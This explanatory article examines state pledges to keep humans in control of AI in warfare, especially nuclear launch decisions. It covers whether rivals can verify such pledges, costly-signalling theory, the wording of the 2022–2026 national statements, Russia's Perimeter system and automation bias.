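# Unilateral and bilateral pledges to keep humans in control of AI in warfare

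## What human control means and what kinds of pledge there are

States that pledge to keep humans in control of AI in warfare promise that people, not artificial intelligence (AI) systems, will make certain military decisions. Most of these pledges concern the decision to use nuclear weapons. France, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly made such a pledge in 2022. The American and Chinese presidents made one in 2024, and US officials reported a broader one after President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Almost none of these pledges gives other states a way to check whether it is being kept.

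Suppose a satellite picks up the heat of several missile launches and a radar then appears to confirm them. Software combines the two reports with intelligence about the other side's forces, estimates where the missiles will land and displays a recommendation to launch before they arrive. An officer on watch has a few minutes to decide whether to report a real attack to the head of state, who must choose a response in the time left.

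People can be present at five points in this sequence: watching the sensors, assessing whether the signals amount to an attack, drawing up a recommendation, taking the decision, and executing the order or refusing to. Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures that connect these points. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, cite estimates that the American version has more than 200 separate systems. Warning data flows into decision support, and both feed the databases that rank targets, so an error in the warning data can affect the ranking. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's first AI centre, worries about such errors in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* and warns that leaders may not know that AI has shaped the information they receive.

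The officer in the scene has a real predecessor in Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Petrov was at his console outside Moscow when his warning system reported five American missiles (Nazir and Imtiaz, *The Algorithm and the Bomb*). He correctly judged the alarm false. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to a malfunction in Oko, the Soviet Union's partly automated early-warning system. Petrov's job was to assess warnings, and he had no authority to launch anything, so a pledge covering only the final decision to launch would have allowed Moscow to replace him with software.

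Specialists disagree about how far AI has already entered these systems. Shanahan saw no evidence in September 2025 that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into them. But participants in workshops described by the Federation of American Scientists (2025) believed that AI was already there, mainly in early warning and signal processing. Saltini and colleagues also cite testimony by General Anthony Cotton, then commander of US nuclear forces, that AI would be "central" to modernising those forces. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as building AI in directly, but Cotton's testimony is hard to reconcile with Shanahan's view. A cautious rival would assume that some AI is already used in sensing and assessment.

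### In, on and out of the loop

The usual vocabulary for human control comes from conventional weapons. A human is *in the loop* when a system cannot act until a person selects or authorises the specific action. A human is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is *out of the loop* when the system acts by itself and nobody can intervene.

These terms correspond roughly to categories in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the directive that governs such weapons in the US armed forces. Its glossary defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only "individual targets or specific target groups" that a human operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Some autonomous weapons are "human-supervised", meaning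 operators have "the ability to intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, updated in March 2026, equates semi-autonomous weapons with a human in the loop, human-supervised weapons with a human on the loop, and fully autonomous weapons with a human out of the loop.

The categories fit imperfectly. A "fire and forget" missile counts as semi-autonomous because a person chose its target, even if nobody can call it back. Human Rights Watch (2013) treats some weapons with a nominal supervisor as out of the loop because it considers the supervision too limited to matter. The Pentagon revised the directive in 2023 and dropped the word "human" before "operator", but the new text still defines an operator as a person, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out.

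The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", not a human in the loop. A commander can meet this requirement by authorising a mission before launch. Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that his Pentagon office deliberately left "human in the loop" out of the revision. Many people have missed this. In CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, Gregory Allen quotes an army colonel and a four-star general who both believed that policy obliged them to keep a human in the decision. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet from July 2026, credits the department with a 2012 definition of "in the loop" that does not appear in the directive. If senior American officers misread their own policy, a foreign government is unlikely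 to know what an American promise of "human control" covers. Su and colleagues find that states in general each understand the phrase differently.

Two weapons illustrate these distinctions. The Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980. Horowitz describes how a person normally controls it but can switch it to an automatic mode when more threats arrive than a human can track. Switching modes moves the operator from in the loop to on the loop. The Harpy, a decades-old Israeli drone that Allen discusses, can circle for up to nine hours until it detects a signal matching an enemy radar in its library, and then attack with no human in the loop. Allen points out that such a weapon does not need machine learning. A pledge about "AI", read narrowly, might therefore not cover it.

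Horowitz would drop the loop vocabulary except for nuclear weapons, because US policy does promise a human in the loop there. Even there, the phrase is incomplete unless it specifies which point in the chain it describes. A state could keep a person in the loop for the decision, on the loop for assessment and out of the loop for sensing, and call the whole arrangement human control. A person's role can also change without any change in the rules. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* describes how automation bias, excessive deference to a machine's output, can turn the person who makes the final decision into one who merely observes it.

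### Why rivals might limit automation, and why each hesitates

Accidents are the most obvious reason for restraint. There have been few nuclear crises, as Su and colleagues note, so a warning or advice system would have little data to learn from. An adversary might also corrupt the data. Paul Scharre, an analyst of military AI, told Breaking Defense (2025) that AI systems handle novelty terribly, and that one that performs well in peacetime could give its users false confidence just before it fails. AI has improved a great deal since he said this in January 2025, but false confidence remains a concern because nobody can test a warning system against a real nuclear attack, and years of correctly reporting no attack are weak evidence of how it would behave during one.

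The other reason is speed. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, warns that systems that push leaders to react faster may raise the risk of miscalculation and nuclear escalation. For example, one side's software might classify a precautionary movement of missile launchers as preparation for an attack and recommend a higher alert. The other side's software might then detect the alert and recommend the same. Each step may be reasonable on the data available, and the leaders may learn of the exchange only after several rounds.

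Two rival states would both gain if both kept humans in control, but a state that does so alone may fear that it will respond too slowly. Su and colleagues give an example from the conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025, when India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at a Pakistani air base near the country's nuclear command centres. According to an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a significant incentive to speed up its response with AI. States face similar pressure over conventional weapons. The Congressional Research Service reports that senior US defence officials have said the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

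How strong the fear should be depends on what a state would gain from speed. Leaders in the opening scene have only minutes because their state is prepared to launch on warning, that is, before the incoming warheads land. The United States keeps that option, and Su and colleagues quote a retired Chinese rocket-force officer who says that China can retaliate in the same way. A state whose submarines would survive a first strike can wait, and Shanahan observes that in some scenarios leaders have days or weeks to deliberate. He also fears that AI could make submarines and mobile launchers easier to find, which would make waiting riskier. But AI that detects an attack sooner could give leaders more time. A promise to keep a person at the final decision would therefore slow a state rather little. Only a promise that also covers sensing and assessment would have protected Petrov's job, and that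 could slow a state much more.

### Kinds of pledge

A *unilateral pledge* is a promise that one state makes without requiring anything in return. In *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, Bidgood and Revill (2026) extend the idea of a unilateral initiative to a group of states. This fits the 2022 promise, which three allies made jointly without requiring anything from Russia or China. *Reciprocal unilateral measures* are matching steps that two states announce separately, without a treaty, as Washington and Moscow did with their nuclear cuts of 1991 and 1992. Bidgood and Revill see this as useful for states with dissimilar forces, since each can tailor its own step. A *bilateral pledge* is a written or spoken promise that two states make together.

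Pledges also differ in form. India's foreign secretary made his country's pledge in a speech to the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026, and Britain made its pledge in a 2022 strategy paper, according to the Arms Control Association. The US Congress wrote a version into the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. A later government can drop a strategy paper quietly, but repealing a statute takes a public vote that a rival would notice. A law may therefore be closer to a costly signal, meaning one that a state planning to cheat would be unwilling to send. A treaty would be more binding still, but no nuclear-armed state has yet accepted one on human control of nuclear weapons.

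A *readout*, a government's own published summary of a meeting, is the form of pledge most open to dispute. After Shenzhen, the United States and China issued no shared summary. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that both sides agreed "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese state agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi urged the two countries to keep AI under human control, with no mention of military operations.

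What a pledge covers matters more than its form to anyone deciding whether to believe it. A state can make a pledge about having a weapon, testing it or using it, or about how it makes decisions.

| Object of the pledge | Example | What a rival can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Having a weapon | US renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | Production plants, stocks, delivery systems |
| Testing a weapon | Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests, 1985 | Shock waves from explosions |
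| Using a weapon | China's policy of no first use of nuclear weapons | Forces and training that fit the promise; proof of a breach comes only with use |
| How a state takes a decision | Human control over nuclear launch | Published rules, and the word of the people involved |

### What outsiders can check

*Verification* means agreed procedures for checking whether another party is keeping its pledge. These may include data exchanges, notifications and on-site inspections. States also monitor each other without any agreement, using their own satellites, seismometers and other sensors, which are known as *national technical means*. Patton and Podvig (2025) stress in *Verification Without a Treaty* that neither inspection nor surveillance settles a case by itself. Somebody has to judge what the evidence shows, and that judgement is partly political.

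Unilateral pledges usually come without agreed verification, so checking compliance depends entirely on surveillance and judgement. These are sometimes enough. In 1991 and 1992 the United States and Russia made the same pledge to remove nuclear weapons from surface ships. Patton and Podvig consider it certain that the American ships carry none, because US military planning and purchasing are open enough for any independent observer to tell. They think Russia probably complied too, but are much less confident because its processes are closed.

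Patton and Podvig also propose *demonstrative verification*, in which a state takes steps on its own initiative to show others that it has kept its promise. In their main example, a state with 300 missile silos promises to load no more than 100. It publishes an encrypted list of 200 empty silos, which it cannot alter afterwards without detection. Every six months a public source of random numbers, such as a lottery, picks one silo from the list, and a day later the state opens it in view of commercial satellites. If the state had secretly loaded 150 silos, at least 50 entries on the list would be false, and each draw would have at least a one in four chance of exposing it. Over two years, or four draws, the chance would rise to about two in three. To avoid exposure, the state would have to unload the extra missiles before each draw and reload them afterwards, and Patton and Podvig doubt that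 it could hide so large an operation.

The scheme works because an empty silo looks different from a full one. Human control cannot be photographed in the same way. A rival could have a picture of every Phalanx in the US fleet and still not know which guns were in automatic mode. Verification is even harder inside a nuclear command post, where a visitor could see an officer at the console but could not tell whether that officer ever rejects the recommendation on the screen. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has publicly explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. Outsiders must rely on doctrine, budgets, training manuals and legislative hearings, the sort of material that settles the question of the American ships. Rivals do not publish such material equally, so two states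 can make identical promises and give each other very different grounds for believing them.

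## When a rival has reason to believe a pledge it cannot check

A government that cannot inspect a rival's command posts has to guess whether the rival will want to keep its pledge of human control. The guess depends on what the rival would gain by breaking the pledge and what harm it would suffer if caught.

As an example with invented numbers, a state could gain 10 units of military advantage by secretly handing software a decision it had promised to leave to people. If its rival found out, the state would lose 30 units, perhaps because the rival would automate its own forces in reply. The state's expected loss is the chance of discovery times 30. At a 20% chance that is 6 units, less than the gain, so the state benefits from cheating, but at 50% it is 15 and the state does better to keep its pledge. The gain and the expected loss are equal at one third, so the rival can rely on the state's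 self-interest only if the chance of discovery is higher than that.

Pledges of human control do poorly on this measure because outsiders have little chance of noticing a breach. A larger loss from discovery can partly make up for this. If the loss were 100, a chance of discovery just above 10% would deter a breach. But if the gain grew to 40 while the loss stayed at 30, even certain discovery would not deter one.

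### Cheap talk and clean years

The rival also has to work out whether the state making the pledge is honest. It learns little from a promise alone if the promise is *cheap talk*, a statement that requires no sacrifice from the speaker, because honest and dishonest states would both make it.

A second illustration shows how belief might grow anyway. Suppose the rival is 50% sure that the state is sincere. The promise itself doesn't change this, because an insincere state would have made the same one. Suppose also that each year the rival has a 30% chance of noticing a breach if the state is cheating, and a 10% chance of its intelligence services raising a false alarm if the state is innocent. A sincere state then has a 90% chance of getting through a year without an alarm, and a cheating state has a 70% chance. After one clean year, the rival's belief rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or about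 56%. After five, it reaches about 78%. One alarm in the sixth year would lower it to about 54%.

The increase comes entirely from the gap between 30% and 10%. If the rival would notice a real breach only 12% of the time, five clean years would raise its confidence in the pledge from 50% to about 53%. Human control inside a warning centre is probably closer to this case. The calculation also assumes that a state that cheats does so from the start. A rival watching in peacetime could not distinguish an honest state from one that plans to hand decisions to software only in a crisis, because both would build up the same clean record.

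Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, uses a model of crisis bargaining to argue that statements can change what a rival believes about a state's intentions even when making them requires no sacrifice. In his model, a threatened state can stand firm or back down, but it can also build arms, change its alliances or strike first. A hostile statement could provoke any of these last three responses, so a state has reason not to make one lightly. A reassuring promise carries no such risk, so the argument probably gives a rival less reason to believe a pledge of human control than a threat. A refusal to make the pledge may be more informative, since a rival can fairly ask why a state would withhold a promise that requires no sacrifice.

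### Four ways to make a promise costly

Costly signals are more credible than cheap talk because a state that planned to cheat would be unwilling to send them. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces one version of this idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in the 1950s that states could make their commitments more credible by tying their own hands.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. Leaders can *tie hands* by creating audience costs, the political damage they will suffer at home if they fail to follow through. Or they can *sink costs* by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) shows that these differ in two respects: when the state incurs the cost, and whether the cost depends on what the state does later. Combining these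 respects differently yields two more kinds of signal. The state incurs *installment costs* in the future whatever it does. It incurs *reducible costs* at once, but can recover them by keeping its word.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). It gave investment in testing facilities as an example of sunk costs and investment in more interpretable AI models as an example of reducible costs. Examples for human control might look like this:

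| Signal | When the state pays | Military-AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks the pledge | A president publicly promises that software will never order a nuclear launch |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does later | A defence ministry builds a large centre for testing military AI |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | A state signs long contracts to keep full crews in its warning centres |
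| Reducible costs | At once, with money back if it keeps the pledge | A state buys costlier AI that operators can question, and recovers the expense through fewer errors while operators remain in charge |

Real signals usually mix these types of cost. Quek's example is an American nuclear base in an allied country, which costs money to build and then to run each year. Staffing a warning centre is similar, since the state trains the crews once and pays them for years. Because the state could stop paying them, a rival would give less weight to the promised future expense.

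Quek tested the four kinds on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each participant read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over territory, and learned that the signal carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant extremely costly. Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Kind of cost | Rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
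|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Only reducible costs helped when they were small. For the other three types, a low-cost signal did no better than a costless one, which fits Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal can reveal a lack of resolve. Even a large installment cost produced no statistically clear improvement over a costless signal. On this evidence, a government that adds a modest gesture to a pledge of human control may get no more credit than it would for the pledge alone. But Quek's participants were judging a threat to fight, not a promise to hold back, and they knew exactly what the signal had cost. They were also more willing to believe costless threats than the theory predicts. In the sunk-cost experiment, 54% of those who read about a costless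 threat found it credible.

The historical cases support the same conclusion. Bidgood and Revill advise governments that want a rival to reciprocate to choose steps that are hard to reverse and require enough sacrifice to show genuine interest. They also advise discussing a step privately with the rival before announcing it, because rivals tend to dismiss surprise announcements as propaganda. The Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests in 1985 also met this suspicion. Private discussion is in slight tension with tying hands, which requires an audience, but a state can do both if it eventually makes the step public.

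### Whether anyone punishes a broken promise

A public pledge constrains a leader only if somebody would punish a breach and the rival expects them to. Most of the research on audience costs concerns leaders who threaten force and then back down. *Backing Out or Backing In?*, by Levy, McKoy and colleagues, also tested a case closer to a pledge of restraint, in which an American president promises to stay out of a conflict and then enters it. According to Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, the experiment found that Americans disapproved more of a president who broke such a promise, and another by Quek in 2017 found similar punishment. However, when Takei and Paolino repeated the work of Levy and colleagues in 2023, the effect did not appear. Voters may punish some broken promises of peace at some times, but this is weak support for a pledge that has to last decades.

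Other countries might punish a broken pledge instead. In May 2024 Takei asked 1,515 American adults to imagine that China or Japan had announced a massive military buildup in the 2030s. Takei told some of them that the buildup departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. This cut the share who would believe China's future commitments by 18 percentage points. The share for Japan fell by 5 points, which could have been chance. Americans apparently judge a rival more harshly than an ally for breaking a commitment. Yet respondents still wanted to cooperate on matters of mutual concern with a country whose word they doubted, so the damage to its reputation might do that country little harm in practice.

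It also matters whether a rival expects a leader's own people to punish him for breaking a pledge. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, described a foreign leader to 1,404 Americans and asked whether his own people would approve of how he had handled a dispute with the United States. When he had made an empty threat, expected approval was 28.6 percentage points lower than when he had made no threat. The drop was about 27 points for a democratic leader and 30 for a dictator, a difference that was not statistically significant. If people reason about promises in the same way, Americans might think that a public pledge binds a Chinese leader about as much as an elected one.

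But governments may not reason like survey respondents. Takei and colleagues acknowledge historical evidence that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave little weight to American domestic politics during the Cuban missile crisis. Quek cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who studied a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that audience costs played a crucial part in any of them.

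Applying these experiments to human control raises a more basic difficulty, because participants learn about the breach from the researchers. If a ministry quietly reduced an officer's role to approving whatever the AI recommended, its voters and its rival might never find out. If they did, the government could argue that its pledge had never covered that part of the system.

The public might not object anyway. *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023) found that Americans' attitudes to autonomous weapons depend significantly on how error-prone they think the weapons are compared with human-operated ones. Better software would then reduce the political penalty for using it. Existing experiments focus almost entirely on Americans, as *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* (2026) points out, so the evidence on other countries is poor.

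### Pledges that enforce themselves

Some pledges do not depend on detection. A state that fears losing control of its own weapons has no overall gain from removing the people who control them, so it will keep the pledge even if nobody is watching. In the terms of the earlier illustration, suppose automation would bring 10 units of advantage through speed but an expected 12 units of harm from the state's own accidents. The net gain is minus 2, so a rational government would leave people in charge without any threat of punishment. CNAS, a Washington think tank, based its proposals for military AI on a similar idea, that all countries share an interest in preventing inadvertent war (CNAS 2021).

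A pledge can still be useful here. A state might automate because it fears its rival is about to, and the rival could remove that reason by credibly stating that it sees no benefit in automation. But the state would have to know that the rival fears accidents, and a rival without that fear could claim to have it.

A rival has the most reason to believe such a pledge when it covers the final decision to launch nuclear weapons. A mistaken launch could destroy the country that made it, and a government whose submarines would survive an attack gains little from the minutes automation would save. Leaders also have a selfish motive, since few would want to give a machine, or anyone else, the power to decide on nuclear war.

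The argument has exceptions. A government that expects a first strike to kill its leaders may want retaliation to go ahead without them, and the Soviet Union deployed a partly automated system for this purpose during the Cold War. Schelling's logic can then work against human control, because a state that automates its retaliation commits itself to carrying out the threat, which may make the threat more believable. The argument is also weaker for sensing and assessment, where software might detect a real attack sooner and a government may persuade itself that a person later in the chain will catch any mistake.

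A rival usually has little reason to believe a pledge about drones that it cannot check. An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator, but a drone that chooses its own targets can carry on without the link. If it attacks the wrong vehicle, people die, but the state that launched it survives. In *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, Sacks (2023) describes the United States and China as investing heavily in technologies such as AI to gain a military advantage, and speed as one of AI's attractions. Each government would therefore gain something by breaking a promise to have a person choose every target, so its rival would need some chance of noticing a violation to believe the promise.

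With missile defence, whether a rival has reason to believe a pledge depends on its wording. Under heavy attack, a ship's crew would have strong reason to switch a gun like the Phalanx to automatic, breaking a promise to keep a human in the loop. A promise to keep a human on the loop is much easier to honour, since the crew wants to be able to stop the gun from shooting at friendly aircraft.

A government's fear of its own software may also fade. If better AI reduced the expected harm from accidents in the illustration from 12 to 4, automation would bring a net gain of 6. If discovery of a breach meant a loss of 30, the rival would then need more than a 20% chance of detecting a breach to deter it, whereas before it needed none. AI has been improving quickly, so a pledge that rests on distrust of it could weaken even if its text stayed the same.

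### When power and intentions change

Patell and Guest (2026) address a harder version of this problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They examine how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI, meaning systems that outperform humans at most or all cognitive tasks, to threaten their survival. A rival that expected such a threat might go to war early to prevent it. The paper is not about human control as such, but it also concerns promises that may become more tempting to break.

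They identify two difficulties. The *power shift* problem is that a commitment has to hold after the state that made it has become far stronger. A financial penalty that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI has made much richer, and a dominant country might no longer care what others think of it. The *type shift* problem is that intentions change. Officials leave, and those who stay may come to want different things once overwhelming power is within reach.

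Their formal model shows which signals could work despite the first difficulty. One state knows privately whether it is restrained or aggressive, and it sends a signal. Its rival then decides whether to attack before the state acquires a decisive advantage. Sunk and installment costs do not help the rival decide, because an aggressive state gains even more than a restrained one from avoiding an early war. It will accept any cost a restrained state would accept, then exploit its advantage later. Tying hands and reducible costs can work if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as the gain. The rival still does not learn which type it faces, but it does not need to, because neither type would profit from a breach.

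As a speculative example of a reducible cost, Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house many of its AI chips abroad and use them remotely. The host country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its pledge.

Similarly, a state that secretly automated would benefit most if its rival believed the pledge of human control and kept its own forces slow. It would be willing to pay for a testing centre to encourage that belief, so the centre would not be good evidence of sincerity. The type shift problem also applies. The rival that reached 78% after five clean years assumed it had watched the same kind of government throughout, and an election or a purge could make much of that record irrelevant.

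Because a state's intentions can change, Patell and Guest recommend continuous diplomacy, which gives a rival fresh evidence of them, even though they class private assurances as cheap talk. They also suggest appointing officials with a record of restraint and giving Congress a firmer say over the use of force, which would make breaking a promise more damaging at home. They expect no single measure to be enough.

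They argue more hopefully that a pledge need not fully convince a rival, because the rival may already doubt that AI can deliver a decisive advantage, that the United States will be the one to get it, or that Washington would use it to destroy other states. Suppose, for illustration, that the rival rates the harm of an early war at 20 and of American domination at 100. It would then attack only if it put the risk of domination above 20%. If it gave each of the three steps a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones had happened, the total risk would be about 22% and it would attack. If a pledge lowered only the last figure to 50%, the total risk would fall to 18% and the rival would hold back, even though it only half believed the pledge.

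When a state pledges human control, its rival must usually decide whether to automate its own forces and accept the accidents that may follow. If the rival doubts that the other side has automated, or that automation would bring a usable advantage, a pledge it only partly believes could be enough to make it wait. But this works only for a government that weighs probabilities. Military planners who prepare for the worst case would find little reassurance in such a pledge, especially in a country with seconds to assess an incoming missile.

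Patell and Guest suggest that the Pentagon could revise its directive on autonomous weapons to signal restraint. They warn that this could backfire, because rivals might read the revision as a hint that Washington knows of some new AI capability, and speed up their own programmes.

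## The pledge to keep humans in nuclear decisions, 2022 to 2026

Nuclear states have been most willing to promise that a person will make the final decision to launch, which is also the promise a rival has most reason to believe. The Arms Control Association lists similar statements from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea.

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by the US Congress, recommended that the main nuclear powers affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". It also wanted the United States to hold talks with Russia and with China on how AI affects crises. Britain acted first when, in its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022, it promised "human political control" of its nuclear weapons and encouraged other nuclear states to do the same.

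In August 2022, Britain, France and the United States submitted a joint paper to the conference reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises those three states, China and Russia as nuclear powers. They promised to maintain human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In October, the Biden administration repeated most of this promise in its Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out US nuclear policy.

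The allies' wording then appeared in documents about military AI in general. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, finds similar language in the original version of an American declaration on responsible military AI, from February 2023. The United States dropped the nuclear sentence when it revised the declaration later that year. The language reappeared in 2024 in the Blueprint for Action, the non-binding outcome of a summit in South Korea. Pakistan endorsed the blueprint, whose wording is broader than any that China or India has used in its own statements.

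In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms-control official at the US State Department, publicly urged China and Russia to match the allies' declarations. Xi joined Biden in a shorter statement that November. Russia took longer, and in February 2025 Saltini still knew of no similar Russian statement, although she reported a consensus among Russian experts that human judgement should and would remain central.

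The remaining statements came in quick succession. China published a white paper on arms control in November 2025, and India's foreign secretary spoke in Geneva in February 2026. Pakistan had meanwhile told the UN that it supported "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse the principle. Ahead of the 2026 NPT review, the Trump administration renewed the American pledge, France recalled the joint pledge of 2022, and Russia offered its own wording. Rivals now have slightly more reason to trust the American pledge than when it was first announced, because it has lasted through a change of president and party.

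### What each wording permits

The pledges cover different points on the path from sensing and assessment, through recommendation and decision, to execution.

| Statement | Key words | Where a person must be |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022 | "human political control" | The decision |
| Britain, France and the US, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" | Every point, if the action is "critical" |
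| US Congress, December 2024 | "positive human actions in execution" | Execution |
| China, November 2025 | "ultimate responsibility" | No particular point |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | The decision, perhaps earlier ones too |
| US, May 2026 | "in all cases", "informing and executing" | Somewhere before the decision, and at execution |
| Russia, 2026 | "decisive role" | No particular point |

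The allies' formula is the broadest because it includes the word "informing". An officer who assesses warnings informs the decision, so this promise would have kept a human in Petrov's role. But it covers only "critical" actions, so a government could decide that sorting radar returns is not critical and automate it without breaking its word. Su and colleagues conclude that states have not yet clearly defined which actions must stay under human oversight.

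The Nuclear Posture Review replaced "human control and involvement" with a human "in the loop". Taken literally, the new wording is stricter, because a person would have to authorise each specific action. But a person could hardly approve every rejection made by software that discards thousands of harmless heat signals a day. The US government therefore either does not regard such filtering as critical or uses "in the loop" loosely.

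The 2026 version of the pledge to keep a human in the loop adds "in all cases" but drops "all actions critical to" the decision. The added phrase appears to rule out exceptions, such as one for a surprise attack that kills the president. Dropping the other phrase may loosen the pledge, since one person somewhere in the warning process could now be enough to satisfy it. It is hard to tell whether the drafters intended either change.

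Congress wrote its version of the pledge into section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. It declared that the use of AI "should not compromise" the principle that people must take positive action to carry out the president's nuclear decisions. This is the pledge's firmest legal form, but the promise is fairly narrow. A person must act before an order goes out, even if AI produced both the warning and the list of options. The word "should" also makes the provision a statement of policy, so it would be difficult to use it to call a particular piece of software illegal.

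The Biden-Xi statement covers only the "decision to use" nuclear weapons, so it doesn't restrict software in any other role. It also doesn't specify when a person must decide. A leader might order in peacetime that missiles be launched if an attack destroys the capital. A human would have made that decision, even if a machine carried it out weeks later with nobody alive to stop it. The American promises rule out such an arrangement because they also cover carrying out the decision.

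India's February statement may cover more than the decision to launch, since putting missiles on alert is also a decision "regarding" nuclear weapons. But India used the verb "will" in February and "should" in October 2026. Its delegate Manish Tewari told a UN committee that October that humans "should" take the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Pakistani planners might notice that changing "will" to "should" replaces a commitment with a principle.

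China's "ultimate responsibility" concerns who answers for an action, not who takes it. A ship's captain is responsible for the ship even while the autopilot steers. The white paper also calls for human control of "all relevant weapons systems" "to prevent unauthorized actions". That would rule out a weapon acting without authorisation, but would allow an automatic response that a commander had authorised in advance. Britain promised political control "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which openly allows for such use.

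Russia told the NPT conference that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", according to a machine translation by the Arms Control Association. The statement covers the whole field of nuclear weapons, but its standard is loose, because a decisive role for people implies some role for machines. Russia also avoided the term "human control". In 2024 it had called human control of AI-equipped weapons an important constraint, but opposed using "meaningful human control" and similar terms in international agreements because international law does not define them.

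### Perimeter

Russia's statement has to be compatible with Perimeter, the partly automated Soviet system for retaliating if the country's leaders are killed. Russia has not published the design, and most of what outsiders know comes from Soviet veterans, notably Valery Yarynich, a missile-forces colonel who worked on it. The American analyst Bruce Blair described Perimeter publicly in 1993, and the journalist David Hoffman gave a fuller account in *The Dead Hand* (2009).

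According to these accounts, Perimeter entered service in 1985. The leadership activates it in a crisis, giving advance permission to retaliate. Sensors monitor for the light, radiation and ground shock of nuclear explosions, and the system checks whether communications with the high command still work. If there have been explosions and the links are dead, a few duty officers in a deep bunker decide whether to launch command rockets, which fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Hoffman reports that Soviet planners also considered a fully automatic version, with no officers, but did not build it.

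Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service. No reliable public account shows what Russia has changed since, or whether the officers are still there. Russia has a reason to stay vague, because an adversary that fears automatic retaliation may be less likely to strike first. Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, alluded to the "Dead Hand" during a public quarrel with Trump in July 2025.

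If the officers remain, Perimeter fits the Russian statement fairly well, since the launch depends on their judgement. It fits less well with the statement's promise of strict oversight by the country's highest leaders, because the system is meant for use when those leaders are dead. Russia could answer that the leaders exercise their oversight by activating Perimeter. It could use the same argument to defend a version without officers, so a rival cannot tell from the pledge which version Russia has.

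### Deciding on what the machine shows

Officers in Perimeter's bunker would know little beyond their sensor readings. This is an extreme case of the main objection to the pledge, which is that a person may formally decide while software determines what looks like an attack and which responses appear on the screen.

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that preventing AI from taking independent control of nuclear weapons does little to reduce the real risks of an unintended launch. They warn that operators may trust a system too much, which is known as automation bias, or distrust it and hesitate when they need to act quickly. Both errors can occur even when the software works as designed. Saltini adds that operators may be unable to tell why an AI system recommends an action.

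Psychologists have found automation bias in the laboratory. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) gave volunteers a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but imperfect. Volunteers with the aid were worse at monitoring than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to report, and they followed its wrong advice when it contradicted their training and instruments that they knew to be accurate.

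In a later experiment closer to military work, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to defer to it, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Training might therefore help, although brief training could conceivably make people more likely to defer.

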